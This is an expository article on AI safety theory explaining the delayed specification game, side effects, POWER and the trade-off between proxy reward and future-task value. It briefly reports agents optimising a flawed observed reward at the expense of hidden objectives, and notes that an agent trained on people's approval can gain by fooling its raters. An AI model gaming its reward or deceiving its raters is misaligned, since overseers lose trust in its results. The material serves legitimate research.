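# Acting before the true objective is known: the trade-off between a proxy reward and the ability to achieve future tasks

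## Background: imperfect objectives, side effects and decisions under uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or the robot it controls) chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. The designer supplies the reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation the agent can reach. This rule is a proxy for what the designer wants, and often a poor one. Designers find its faults by watching the agent, then correct it. The agent has to act before the rule is corrected, and some of its actions are irreversible.

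*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies a simple model in which an agent acts on an imperfect objective before receiving a better one. It proves that the agent should weigh reward under its current best guess against its ability to achieve the objectives it may later receive.

In the standard example, which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going round takes longer. The designer can then add a penalty for breaking vases, and the robot will go round in future. But the first vase is already broken, so the robot can no longer earn reward on a later task such as putting flowers in it, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues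 (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*.

Researchers call this kind of damage a side effect, meaning a change that the task did not require and that lowers the value attainable under the true objective. The true objective is the reward function the designer wants optimised, whether or not anyone has written it down. Breaking eggs to make an omelette is not a side effect, because the omelette requires it. Nudging a chair that nobody cares about is not one either, because it does not lower that value. The definition depends on the true objective, which the agent does not have, so the agent cannot simply calculate its side effects and subtract them.

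### Why designers leave things out

A designer who worries about the vase in advance can penalise breaking it. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every such disruption. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under the fridge while crossing a room, because no designer thought to penalise that. If a reward function has no term for credit cards, an agent that optimises it will sacrifice any number of them for a tiny gain on the task.

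Krakovna and colleagues connect this with the frame problem, the old difficulty in artificial intelligence of stating everything an action leaves unchanged. The designer of a reward function faces the same difficulty, having to specify what the agent should do and also an endless list of things it should leave alone.

Designers sometimes leave things out of a reward function because they run short of time, make mistakes, or don't know how desirable different situations are relative to one another. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a subtler cause. Its fictional engineer, Alice, builds a robot to drive to a target over dirt paths and grass. Her reward function favours speed and discourages driving on grass, and it works in all her tests. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice would have wanted to penalise. On ground without lava, the robot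 behaves exactly the same with or without that penalty, so no amount of testing there could have revealed the omission. Alice would have had to imagine a situation she had never seen.

Better learning does not close the gap between the observed reward and the true objective either. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built test worlds of at most ten by ten cells, with two scores: a reward the agent observes, and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers want. In one world, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal, so the observed reward favours the short route, even though taking it pushes the box where the agent can never retrieve it. The hidden function subtracts a further 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Across the test worlds, two deep reinforcement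 learning agents learned to optimise the observed reward quite well, but did poorly on the hidden function wherever the two scores differed. Leike and colleagues expected this result. They concede that the test is in a sense unfair, because it grades agents on something they never observe, but argue that real deployments are likely to be unfair in the same way.

Language models now write many reward functions, but the process is still trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that automate the whole loop, in which a model proposes a reward function, a learning algorithm trains an agent on it, the system evaluates the agent's behaviour, and the model revises the function. The resulting reward functions typically far surpass human-written ones on benchmark scores. But one agent trained this way to scratch a simulated patient's itch scored well on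 the benchmark's own reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people, both authors, rated the agents' behaviour for the study, but the force was measured and does not depend on their judgement.

### Specification as repeated correction

If designers will get the objective wrong at first, it makes sense to judge an agent over the whole process of correcting it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes specification as a game played in rounds. In each round, the designers provide a reward function, the agent computes and follows a policy that optimises it, and the designers watch and correct the reward function for the next round. A good agent has low regret over the whole game, where regret is how much less reward it earns, measured by the correct reward function,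 than an agent that had that function from the start.

Under this measure, two mistakes that lose the same amount in the first round can differ greatly in total loss. Suppose a factory robot runs a machine that produces goods worth 10 in each of ten rounds, and the designers correct the robot's instructions after the first round. If the robot goes to the wrong place in the first round and fails to run the machine, the factory loses 10. If the robot wrecks the machine, the factory loses 10 in that round and another 90 over the next nine, even if the robot follows its corrected instructions perfectly.

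Much of reward design takes place in simulation, where this distinction hardly shows. When a simulated episode ends, the software restores the starting state and undoes any damage to the robot. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes designers testing a robot in more and more environments to find a suitable reward function before deployment, and notes that some further environment will almost inevitably expose a fault. After deployment, nobody resets the environment, so each task begins in the state the previous one left behind.

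Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent should treat the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* extends this to every later revision of the reward function. Such an agent considers a range of possible objectives, some more probable than others, instead of taking a single one literally. Working out what it should do requires a little of the mathematics of sequential decisions.

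### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an agent acting step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard definitions. An MDP has five parts, which the room with the vase can illustrate. Suppose the robot starts at the near door, the straight route through the vase takes two steps, the route around it takes four, and the run ends at the far door.

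| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| States, $S$ | The situations the world can be in | Robot at the near door, vase whole |
| Actions, $A$ | What the agent can do at each step | Move forward, left or right, or stay put |
| Transitions, $T(s,a,s')$ | The probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ | Moving into the vase breaks it with probability 1; no action mends it |
| Reward, $R(s)$ | The number the agent collects in state $s$ | 1 at the far door, 0 elsewhere |
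| Discount factor, $\gamma$ | A number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards | With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 two steps away counts as $0.9^2 = 0.81$ |

Kaelbling and colleagues let the reward depend on both the state and the action, while Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli let it depend only on the state. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. The discount factor $\gamma$ can also be read as the probability that the run continues after each step, because the discounted sum of rewards equals the expected total reward of a run that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step.

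A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action in each state. "Go forward, but go round anything in the way" is a policy. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s, \pi(s), s')\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

A policy's value in a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of the state it leads to next. From the near door, the policy that goes round the vase has value $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, and the one that goes straight through has value 0.81.

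The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest value that any policy achieves from state $s$, so at the near door it is 0.81. A policy that achieves this value in every state is optimal, and here the optimal policy breaks the vase. A designer who remembers the vase can fix this by assigning a reward of −0.2 to the state in which the robot stands among the pieces. The value of the straight route then falls to $0.81 - 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.63$, which is lower than the value of the route around the vase. This change does not solve the problem with the electrical socket.

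Optimal value also measures what the robot can still achieve. If a different objective gives a reward of 1 for putting flowers in the vase, and the robot needs three steps to do it, the optimal value is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. Correcting the reward function after the vase breaks is too late for this objective, because the correction changes $R$ but not the transitions $T$, and no transition leads from the pieces back to the vase.

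### Hidden information and beliefs

In an MDP, the agent always observes the state and has a definite reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the model does not specify where that reward function comes from. A partially observable MDP, which was designed for agents that are unsure of the state, can also represent an agent that is unsure of its objective.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent does not see the state directly. After each action it receives an observation, and the model includes the probability of each observation in each state. The agent summarises its evidence in a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states, which it updates after each observation.

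Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. Cell 3 is the goal. The robot can recognise the goal but cannot tell the other cells apart. It can move east or west. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and the robot stays where it is if a wall blocks it. At first the robot is equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. It can be in cell 1 now only if it started in cell 1 or 2 and the move went west, which has probability $\tfrac13 \times 0.1 + \tfrac13 \times 0.1 \approx 0.067$. Cells 2 and 4 each get $\tfrac13 \times 0.9 = 0.3$. The remaining third is the probability that the move ended at the goal. Since the robot did not see the goal, it sets that probability to 0 and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Its new belief is 0.10, 0.45, 0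 and 0.45 for cells 1 to 4.

The agent's expected reward under a belief is the average of the rewards in the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. If cell 4 gave a reward of 10 and the others gave 0, the robot would now expect 4.5. With this averaging rule, the belief itself can serve as the state of an ordinary MDP, and an optimal policy for that MDP is optimal for the original problem.

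An unknown objective fits into this model if it becomes part of the state. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) did this for computer assistants that cannot observe their users' goals, such as which dish to cook or which folder to open. Each state consists of the visible situation and the hidden goal. Actions change the situation, but the goal stays fixed throughout an episode. The model can also be seen as a collection of MDPs, one per goal, where the assistant is in one of them but does not know which. Earlier experiments with models of this family used around ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about $10^{400}$.

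With reward functions as the hidden component, the agent starts with a prior over objectives, $D$, which gives a probability to each reward function that might be the true one. As long as the agent observes nothing that bears on the objective, its belief about the objective stays equal to $D$. The reward it expects in a state is then the average over the possible reward functions,

$$\bar{R}(s) = \sum_{R} D(R)\, R(s),$$

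and this average serves as its proxy reward, the reward it acts on until someone reveals the true objective.

### Why the average is not enough

An agent in this position should not just maximise the proxy reward, because that ignores which objectives it will still be able to achieve later. Suppose the owner of the vase will announce tomorrow whether she wants it whole, for a party, or in pieces, for a mosaic. The two are equally likely, and each day the vase earns +1 if it is in the condition she wants and −1 if it is not. Averaged over the two objectives, a whole vase and a broken one both earn 0 tonight, so the proxy reward favours neither. But if the vase is still whole tomorrow, the robot can leave it or smash it as she asks, and earn +1 either way. If the vase is already in pieces, the robot earns +1 or −1 with equal probability, an average of 0. The robot should therefore leave the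 vase alone tonight.

The example depends on the robot being able to break the vase but not mend it. If it could mend the vase just as quickly, it could wait equally well with the vase broken or intact. An agent that will learn its true objective later should therefore avoid closing off possibilities now, at least when keeping them open requires little sacrifice. *Conservative Agency* extends this idea with attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will usually stay able to pursue the right one, even if the right one is not among the goals the penalty covers.

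Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli give two everyday examples. An Uber driver without a passenger may drive to a spot near many probable customers, and an empty restaurant prepares for a range of orders at the times it expects people to arrive. The driver uses fuel and the restaurant does kitchen work to be able to do more when a request comes, rather than to avoid damage. How much they should prepare depends on how soon a request is likely to come and which requests are likely, so a precise answer needs a model of both.

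## The model: a human who reveals the objective later

Turner and colleagues model the waiting driver and the empty restaurant as a delayed specification game between a human and an agent. The human knows the true objective from the start but says nothing at first. The agent sees everything except the objective and has to act in the meantime. At some point the human announces the whole objective, and the agent pursues it from then on. The game belongs to a family of models that researchers had been developing for about fifteen years, most of which give the human much more to do.

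### Assistance games

An assistance game has two players, a human and an agent, who act in the same world and share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The agent, usually called the assistant or the robot in this literature, starts with a prior over objectives. An agent trained on people's approval can gain by fooling the people who rate it. *AssistanceZero* points out that an assistance game removes this incentive, because the agent's score depends on the human's actual objective, not her feedback.

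The family began with computer assistants that cannot observe their users' goals. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) illustrates the problem with a doorman. A person walks through a grid of rooms to fetch something and has to open each door on her way. The doorman can open doors for her but doesn't know what she is fetching. He could ask her, open the doors that lead to her most likely goal, or open doors that would help with many possible goals. The driver who waits near a lot of probable customers uses the last strategy.

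The doorman also learns by watching the person. She follows a fixed rule, not necessarily a good one, that depends on where she is and what she wants, so each step she takes is evidence about her goal. Fern and Tadepalli consider a person who accepts any help that suits her goal and ignores the rest. They show that if an assistant always offers the help most likely to be welcome, each wrong offer rules out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely goals, the assistant makes at most three wrong offers.

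Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the person as a second player, who can take into account what the robot will learn from her actions. In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot does not know. She makes two items of her choice, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

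Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.49 and that the robot initially considers all values equally likely. If the human makes two staples, the option she values most, the robot infers only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. Its best guess is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth $90 \times 0.51 = 45.9$ to her. If she instead makes one of each item, the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She loses 0.02 on her own two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. A human who ignored the robot would never make one of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that designers should expect people to teach in this way.

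Teaching makes the game harder to analyse because each player's best behaviour depends on the other's. In the version that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses, the human's best action depends on the objective, the state of the world and the agent's current beliefs. Fixing the human's policy simplifies the problem, since only the agent then has decisions to make. Rohin Shah and colleagues, whose definition of an assistance game Turner and colleagues adopt, showed that the agent then faces an ordinary POMDP. The human is again part of the environment, as in the doorman's world.

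### The delayed specification game

Turner and colleagues fix the human's policy and make it about as simple as possible. The table shows how the parts of their game correspond to their two everyday examples.

| Part of the game | Driver without a passenger | Restaurant without customers |
|---|---|---|
| State, which both players see | Where the car is and how much fuel it has | Which ingredients are ready and which ovens are hot |
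| True reward function, which only the human sees | The trip the customer wants | The meal the customer wants |
| Prior over objectives, $D$ | How often customers request each trip | How often customers order each dish |
| Human's message | The request | The order |
| Revelation time, $t$ | When the request arrives | When the customer orders |

The sets of states and actions are finite. In a world with 100 states, a reward function is a list of 100 real numbers, and the prior $D$ can spread its probability over all such lists. Reward depends only on the current state, so the model can represent a passenger who cares whether the driver ran a red light on the way only if the state records whether the driver did so.

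At each step, the human can either do nothing or announce a reward function. The announcement is a single action, however many states there are. Turner and colleagues call a game communicative if the human's actions have no effect on the world. Theirs is communicative because the announcement only tells the agent which reward function to optimize.

The human sends the agent the reward function itself, so the agent does not have to interpret the message. Interpretation is a difficulty in other assistance games, such as the one Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, where the human uses her choices as a code to tell a robot what she has learned. The pair can learn as well as possible this way, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes her choices with a different scheme from the one she used.

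The human makes her announcement at a random step $t$. The distribution of this time is written $\mathcal{T}$, and it does not depend on anything that has happened in the game. If $R$ is the true reward function, the human's policy is

$$\pi^{\mathrm{H}}(\text{history up to step } t,\; R) = \begin{cases} \text{announce } R & \text{with probability } \mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T}=t), \\ \text{do nothing} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

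The probability in this formula is the chance, as seen from the start of the game, that the request arrives at a given step. Suppose the request is equally likely to arrive at step 1, 2 or 3, so that each step has a chance of 1/3 from the start. If nothing arrives at step 1, the chance for step 2 rises to 1/2, and if nothing arrives then either, the request is certain to come at step 3. A human who instead took a fresh chance of 1/3 at each step would never make a request in $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%, of games. The simplest way to picture the model is that the human draws the time of the request once, before the game begins, and then waits for it.

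The agent's policy, $\pi^{\mathrm{A}}$, can depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Its score is the expected discounted reward under the true objective,

$$\mathrm{ER}(\pi^{\mathrm{A}}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i} R(s_i)\right],$$

where $s_i$ is the state at step $i$. The expectation is an average over the reward functions in $D$, the possible revelation times and any randomness in the world. A policy that makes this score as high as possible is a solution of the game.

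The sum starts at step 0, so the true objective counts even before the agent knows it. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent does not see the rewards it is earning. Seeing them would gradually reveal the objective, since each visit to a state would show the agent that state's reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead studies a game in which the assistant sees the reward after each round and can learn from it, but never observes the human's preferences, which can change from round to round.

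Turner and colleagues concede that their human policy is simplistic, but argue that it captures many real situations. The restaurant example mostly fits, because a customer usually orders everything at once and then waits. It fits less well after the meal, since the objective announced in the game lasts forever, while a restaurant goes on to serve other customers, each of whom would need a new game.

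### Why silence carries no information about the objective

Until the human announces the true reward function, the agent observes only the state of the world, its own actions and the human's silence. These give no evidence about which reward function is true, because neither the way the world changes nor the distribution of the revelation time depends on it.

Bayes' rule makes this explicit. Suppose the human has said nothing up to and including step $k$. The chance of this is $\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T}>k)$ whatever the true objective is, so the agent's new belief in a reward function $R$ is

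$$\frac{D(R)\,\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T}>k)}{\sum_{R'} D(R')\,\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T}>k)} = D(R).$$

The factor $\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T}>k)$ cancels and the probabilities $D(R')$ add up to 1, so the agent's belief about the objective doesn't change, however long it waits.

This would fail if some objectives tended to be announced earlier than others, which the delayed specification game rules out. Suppose that 60% of a driver's customers are at the station and 40% at the hospital, and that half of the station customers send their request within the first hour, but only a tenth of the hospital customers do. After an hour without a request, the station has weight $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ and the hospital has weight $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. The probability that the customer is at the hospital has risen from 40% to about 55%, and the driver may want to move.

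Silence does carry information about timing. In the example with three possible steps, a driver who has heard nothing after step 2 knows that the request will come at step 3, but has learned nothing about where the customer will be.

The human announces $R$ only if $R$ is the true reward function, so the agent's probability for $R$ jumps to 1 after the announcement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, when both players behave optimally, a robot in their kind of game needs to track only the current state and its belief about the objective. In most assistance games that belief can take many values as evidence comes in, but here it stays at $D$ until the announcement makes the agent certain of the true reward function.

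### What to do after the announcement

An agent that knows the true objective should pursue it as well as it can. Turner and colleagues state as a lemma that if the game has a solution, it has one in which the agent, after hearing $R$, follows an optimal policy for $R$ for the rest of the game.

To prove it, take any solution and consider a history in which the human announces $R$ at step $t$, when the world is in state $s_t$. The rewards from earlier steps are fixed, and nothing the agent does now can change them. The announcement is true, so $R$ determines all later rewards. The human's later actions have no effect on the world, so the agent faces an ordinary MDP with a known reward function, starting in $s_t$. By the definition of optimal value, the most it can expect to add to its score from here is

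$$\gamma^{t}\, V^*_R(s_t),$$

and an optimal policy for $R$ achieves exactly this. (The agent can already use the message in state $s_t$, which is how Turner and colleagues count the steps in their proofs.)

We can change the solution so that it follows an optimal policy for the announced reward function after every such history. This cannot lower the expected reward after any of these histories, and it doesn't change the agent's behaviour before the announcement. The new policy therefore scores at least as high as the old one. Since the old one already had the highest possible score, the new one is also a solution.

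The lemma allows for solutions that do not behave like this. A policy could respond absurdly to an announcement that has probability zero and still be a solution, because that case does not affect the average. Turner and colleagues set such policies aside, which loses nothing.

Fern and colleagues similarly observed that if their assistant knew the user's goal, its problem would reduce to an MDP, which is much easier to solve than the original problem with a hidden goal. Their assistants usually have to guess the goal from what the user does, and may never be certain of it. In the delayed specification game, the agent learns the objective for certain when the human announces it, so it faces the easier problem from then on.

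### The prefix policy

A complete policy for the driver would have to cover every possible request, at every time and in every place the car might be. By the lemma, the driver takes the best route once the request arrives, and finding the best route to a known destination is a standard problem. The driver then only has to decide where to go before the request arrives.

Turner and colleagues call the agent's policy up to that point its prefix policy, meaning the part that applies to histories in which the human has done nothing. A prefix policy is optimal if it is part of a solution to the whole game. The agent follows the prefix policy $\pi$ until step $t$ and an optimal policy for $R$ from then on, so the choice of $\pi$ determines the agent's expected score.

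The prefix policy cannot depend on the true objective, because the agent doesn't know it yet. A driver who doesn't know whether the next customer will be at the station or the hospital has to choose one place to wait, or one route to cruise along, before the request arrives. The agent therefore has to judge a state by what it could do from there under each possible objective.

The best action can depend on the time, however. A cook who expects the first customers at noon has little reason to heat the ovens at nine, but good reason to at half past eleven. The cook's prior over dishes is the same at both times, and only the chance that an order will come soon has changed.

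### The assumptions

The argument so far, and the results that Turner and colleagues derive from it, depend on the following assumptions.

1. The time of the announcement does not depend on anything the agent does, or on which objective is the true one.
2. The announcement is complete and truthful. The human knows the whole objective and states all of it in one message, which the agent understands perfectly.
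3. The agent gets no evidence about the objective before the announcement, whether from the rewards it earns or from the way the human behaves.
4. The true objective is one of those that $D$ covers, and the probabilities in $D$ are the right ones to average over.
5. The agent can see the current state and knows how its actions change the world, so it can work out what it would be able to achieve from any state.
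6. After the announcement, the agent drops the proxy reward and pursues the announced objective alone, and that objective never changes again.

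## Why the best policy is a trade-off: the derivation

A prefix policy affects the agent's score through the reward the agent earns before the announcement, under an objective it doesn't know yet, and through the state it is in when the announcement comes. Turner and colleagues prove that the score is a sum of two terms, one for each effect. They prove this by splitting the agent's rewards at the announcement and averaging the two parts separately.

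### Splitting the rewards

Suppose the human announces $R$ at step $t$. By then the prefix policy $\pi$ has taken the agent through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_t$. From $s_t$ onwards the agent follows an optimal policy for $R$, so its expected total is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i R(s_i) + \gamma^t V^*_R(s_t).$$

The sum stops at $t-1$ because $V^*_R(s_t)$ already includes the reward in $s_t$.

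The agent has to choose $\pi$ before it knows $R$ or $t$, so it averages over both. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages (mathematicians call this linearity of expectation), which means that each step can be treated on its own. Let $P_\pi(s_i = s)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $i$. This probability is the same under every objective, because the agent cannot steer by an objective it doesn't know. Its expected reward at step $i$ is therefore

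$$\sum_R D(R) \sum_s P_\pi(s_i = s)\, R(s) = \sum_s P_\pi(s_i = s)\, \bar{R}(s).$$

On the right, the proxy reward $\bar{R}$ has replaced the unknown true reward.

This step relies on two of the model's assumptions: the agent doesn't see its rewards, and the revelation time doesn't depend on the objective.

The second part works in the same way. The prefix policy chose the route to $s_t$ without knowing the objective, so the agent's expected value at the announcement is the average of the optimal values in that state,

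$$V^*_D(s) = \sum_R D(R)\, V^*_R(s).$$

This is the future-task value of $s$. To calculate it, take each objective in the prior, work out the best the agent could do from $s$ if it heard that objective now, and average the results. Putting the two parts together gives

$$\mathrm{ER}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, \mathcal{T}}\Big[\bar{R}(s_0) + \gamma \bar{R}(s_1) + \dots + \gamma^{t-1} \bar{R}(s_{t-1}) + \gamma^t V^*_D(s_t)\Big],$$

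where the average is over the revelation time and the states that the agent visits under $\pi$.

The score is the expected proxy reward up to the announcement, plus the discounted future-task value of the state the agent is in at that point. If the agent knew $t$ in advance, it would face an ordinary $t$-step MDP, with the proxy reward at each step and a reward of $V^*_D(s_t)$ at the end.

The vase example shows what the second term, the future-task value, measures. The owner is equally likely to want the vase whole or in pieces, and the robot earns +1 each day the vase is as she wants it and −1 each day it is not. Suppose the vase is whole when she says what she wants. With $\gamma = 0.9$, if she wants it whole, the robot earns 1 every day forever, which is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. If she wants pieces, the robot loses 1 that day, smashes the vase and earns 1 every later day, which is worth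 $-1 + 9 = 8$. The future-task value of the whole vase is the average, 9. A broken vase can't be repaired, so it is worth 10 if she wants pieces and −10 if she wants it whole, and its future-task value is 0. The proxy reward is 0 in both states, so only the second term gives the robot a reason to leave the vase alone.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues state their theorem using a slightly different measure, called POWER. It comes from an earlier paper by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which formally defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals.

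Future-task value nearly fits that description, but it has two defects as a measure of power. It includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, and the agent has no control over that. It also tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the agent is then adding up rewards that hardly shrink. POWER subtracts the current state's reward and rescales the rest:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

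The factor $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ in front converts a total into a rate. A steady reward of $r$ from the next step onwards has a total value of $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by the factor gives back $r$. In the vase example, the intact vase has POWER $\tfrac{0.1}{0.9} \times 9 = 1$ and the broken one has POWER 0. With the vase intact, the robot can earn 1 a day from tomorrow, whatever the owner turns out to want.

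*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* computes POWER in some cases where each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has POWER $\tfrac12$, its average reward. If the agent can either stay or move to a second state and stay there, it will pick the better of the two, and its POWER is $\tfrac23$. If it can visit the second state but must come straight back each time, its POWER lies in between (about 0.59 for $\gamma = 0.9$), since it can collect the second state's reward only every other step.

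POWER cannot exceed the average, over the objectives in $D$, of the highest reward in any state. It equals this ceiling if the agent can reach any state in one step and stay there. With $n$ states and uniform rewards, the ceiling is $n/(n+1)$. Adding a second state raises the ceiling by 0.17, while adding a tenth raises it by less than 0.01, so an extra option is worth less to an agent that already has many.

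Rearranging the definition gives an identity that links the two measures:

$$V^*_D(s) = \bar{R}(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \mathrm{POWER}_D(s, \gamma).$$

### The theorem in the paper's form

To get from the plain form to the paper's, multiply the score by $1-\gamma$, which doesn't change which policy is best, and apply the identity to the last term:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t\, V^*_D(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t\, \bar{R}(s_t) + \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathrm{POWER}_D(s_t, \gamma).$$

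The first piece on the right is the proxy reward at step $t$, which is exactly the next term of the sum that stopped at $t-1$. Moving it into the sum gives Theorem 2.7:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{ER}(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi, \mathcal{T}}\Big[\bar{R}(s_0) + \gamma \bar{R}(s_1) + \dots + \gamma^t \bar{R}(s_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi, \mathcal{T}}\Big[\gamma^{t+1}\, \mathrm{POWER}_D(s_t, \gamma)\Big].$$

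Apart from the constant factor, the two forms give every prefix policy the same score. They differ only in where they count the reward of $s_t$. Future-task value includes it, so the sum ends at $t-1$, while POWER leaves it out, so the sum must run to $t$.

In this form, the weights on the two terms add up to 1. For a given revelation time, the weights on the proxy rewards total $1-\gamma^{t+1}$, and the weight on POWER is $\gamma^{t+1}$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, these weights are as follows.

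| Revelation time $t$ | Weight on proxy reward | Weight on POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 64% | 36% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

An agent should therefore care mostly about the state it will be in when it learns its objective if it expects to learn it soon, and mostly about the proxy reward if it expects a long wait. The best policy also depends on how much the agent can change each quantity. For example, at $t = 0$, POWER carries 99% of the weight, but the agent cannot change it.

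### One policy for all objectives, then one for each

The agent averages the rewards before the announcement because a single policy has to serve every objective in the prior. For the period afterwards, it averages the optimal values, since it can then use a different policy for each objective.

Consider an agent that will never hear its objective. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner of this kind, which watches an expert, forms a probability distribution over what the expert might be after, and then has to settle on one policy. They proved that the best choice is an optimal policy for the average reward function. For a fixed policy, the value of a state is a weighted sum of the rewards in all the states,

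$$V^\pi_R(s) = \sum_{s'} w_\pi(s, s')\, R(s'),$$

where the weight $w_\pi(s, s')$ is the expected number of visits to $s'$, with later visits discounted. The weights depend on the policy and not on the reward, so averaging over objectives simply turns $R$ into $\bar{R}$. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, extended the proof to worlds that may have infinitely many states. They used it to justify training a model to predict the average reward from a person's behaviour, since an agent that gets no further information needs nothing else.

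An agent that will hear its objective can do at least as well, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\Big[\max_\pi V^\pi_R(s)\Big] \;\geq\; \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\big[V^\pi_R(s)\big].$$

The left side is the future-task value $V^*_D(s)$, and by Ramachandran and Amir's theorem the right side is $V^*_{\bar{R}}(s)$, the best the agent can do for the average objective. The inequality holds because any single policy earns at most the optimal value under each objective, so its average value across objectives is at most the average of the optimal values.

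The difference between the two sides is the value of the announcement to an agent in state $s$. It is zero if one policy is best for every objective in the prior, either because the objectives agree or because the agent has no choices left. In the vase example, the difference is $9 - 0 = 9$ while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, because the owner's instructions then no longer change anything the robot can do.

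The difference also tends to grow with the stakes. If each day with the vase brought +3 or −3 instead of +1 or −1, the proxy reward would still be 0 in both states, but the future-task value of the whole vase would rise from 9 to 27. No adjustment to the agent's planning for $\bar{R}$ could make up for ignoring the announcement, because averaging the objectives removes the information about how much they disagree.

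Economists call the advantage of keeping the vase whole "quasi-option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could restore. The OECD's account of cost–benefit analysis gives three conditions for such a value to arise: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. The robot's choice meets all three. If any one were missing, quasi-option value would give the robot no reason to wait.

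### Special cases

Under some conditions one of the two terms drops out.

If the proxy reward is the same in every state, all prefix policies earn the same from it. Only the agent's options matter, so it should maximise its expected discounted POWER at the revelation time. This applies to the vase example. It also applies when the prior draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution, which might suit a designer who has no idea what the agent will later have to do. The agent can have few options at times when the objective is unlikely to be revealed, just as a driver can let the tank run low at four in the morning if the car has fuel by the time anyone is likely to call.

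If POWER is the same in every state, only the proxy reward matters, so the agent should maximise its expected proxy reward up to and including step $t$. POWER is equal in all states when the agent can reach any state in one step and stay there, because nothing it does now restricts what it can do later. The paper's Proposition 2.8 prints the sum as ending at $t-1$, but its proof correctly uses $t$. If the announcement always came at step 1, the printed version would make every prefix policy optimal, although the agent would do better to spend step 1 in the state with the highest proxy reward. The sum does end at $t-1$ if future-task value, rather than POWER, is equal in all states, as the plain form of the result shows. If both the proxy reward and POWER are equal in all states, every prefix policy is optimal.

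With a discount factor of 0, only the reward in the agent's starting state counts. No action can change that reward, so again every prefix policy is optimal.

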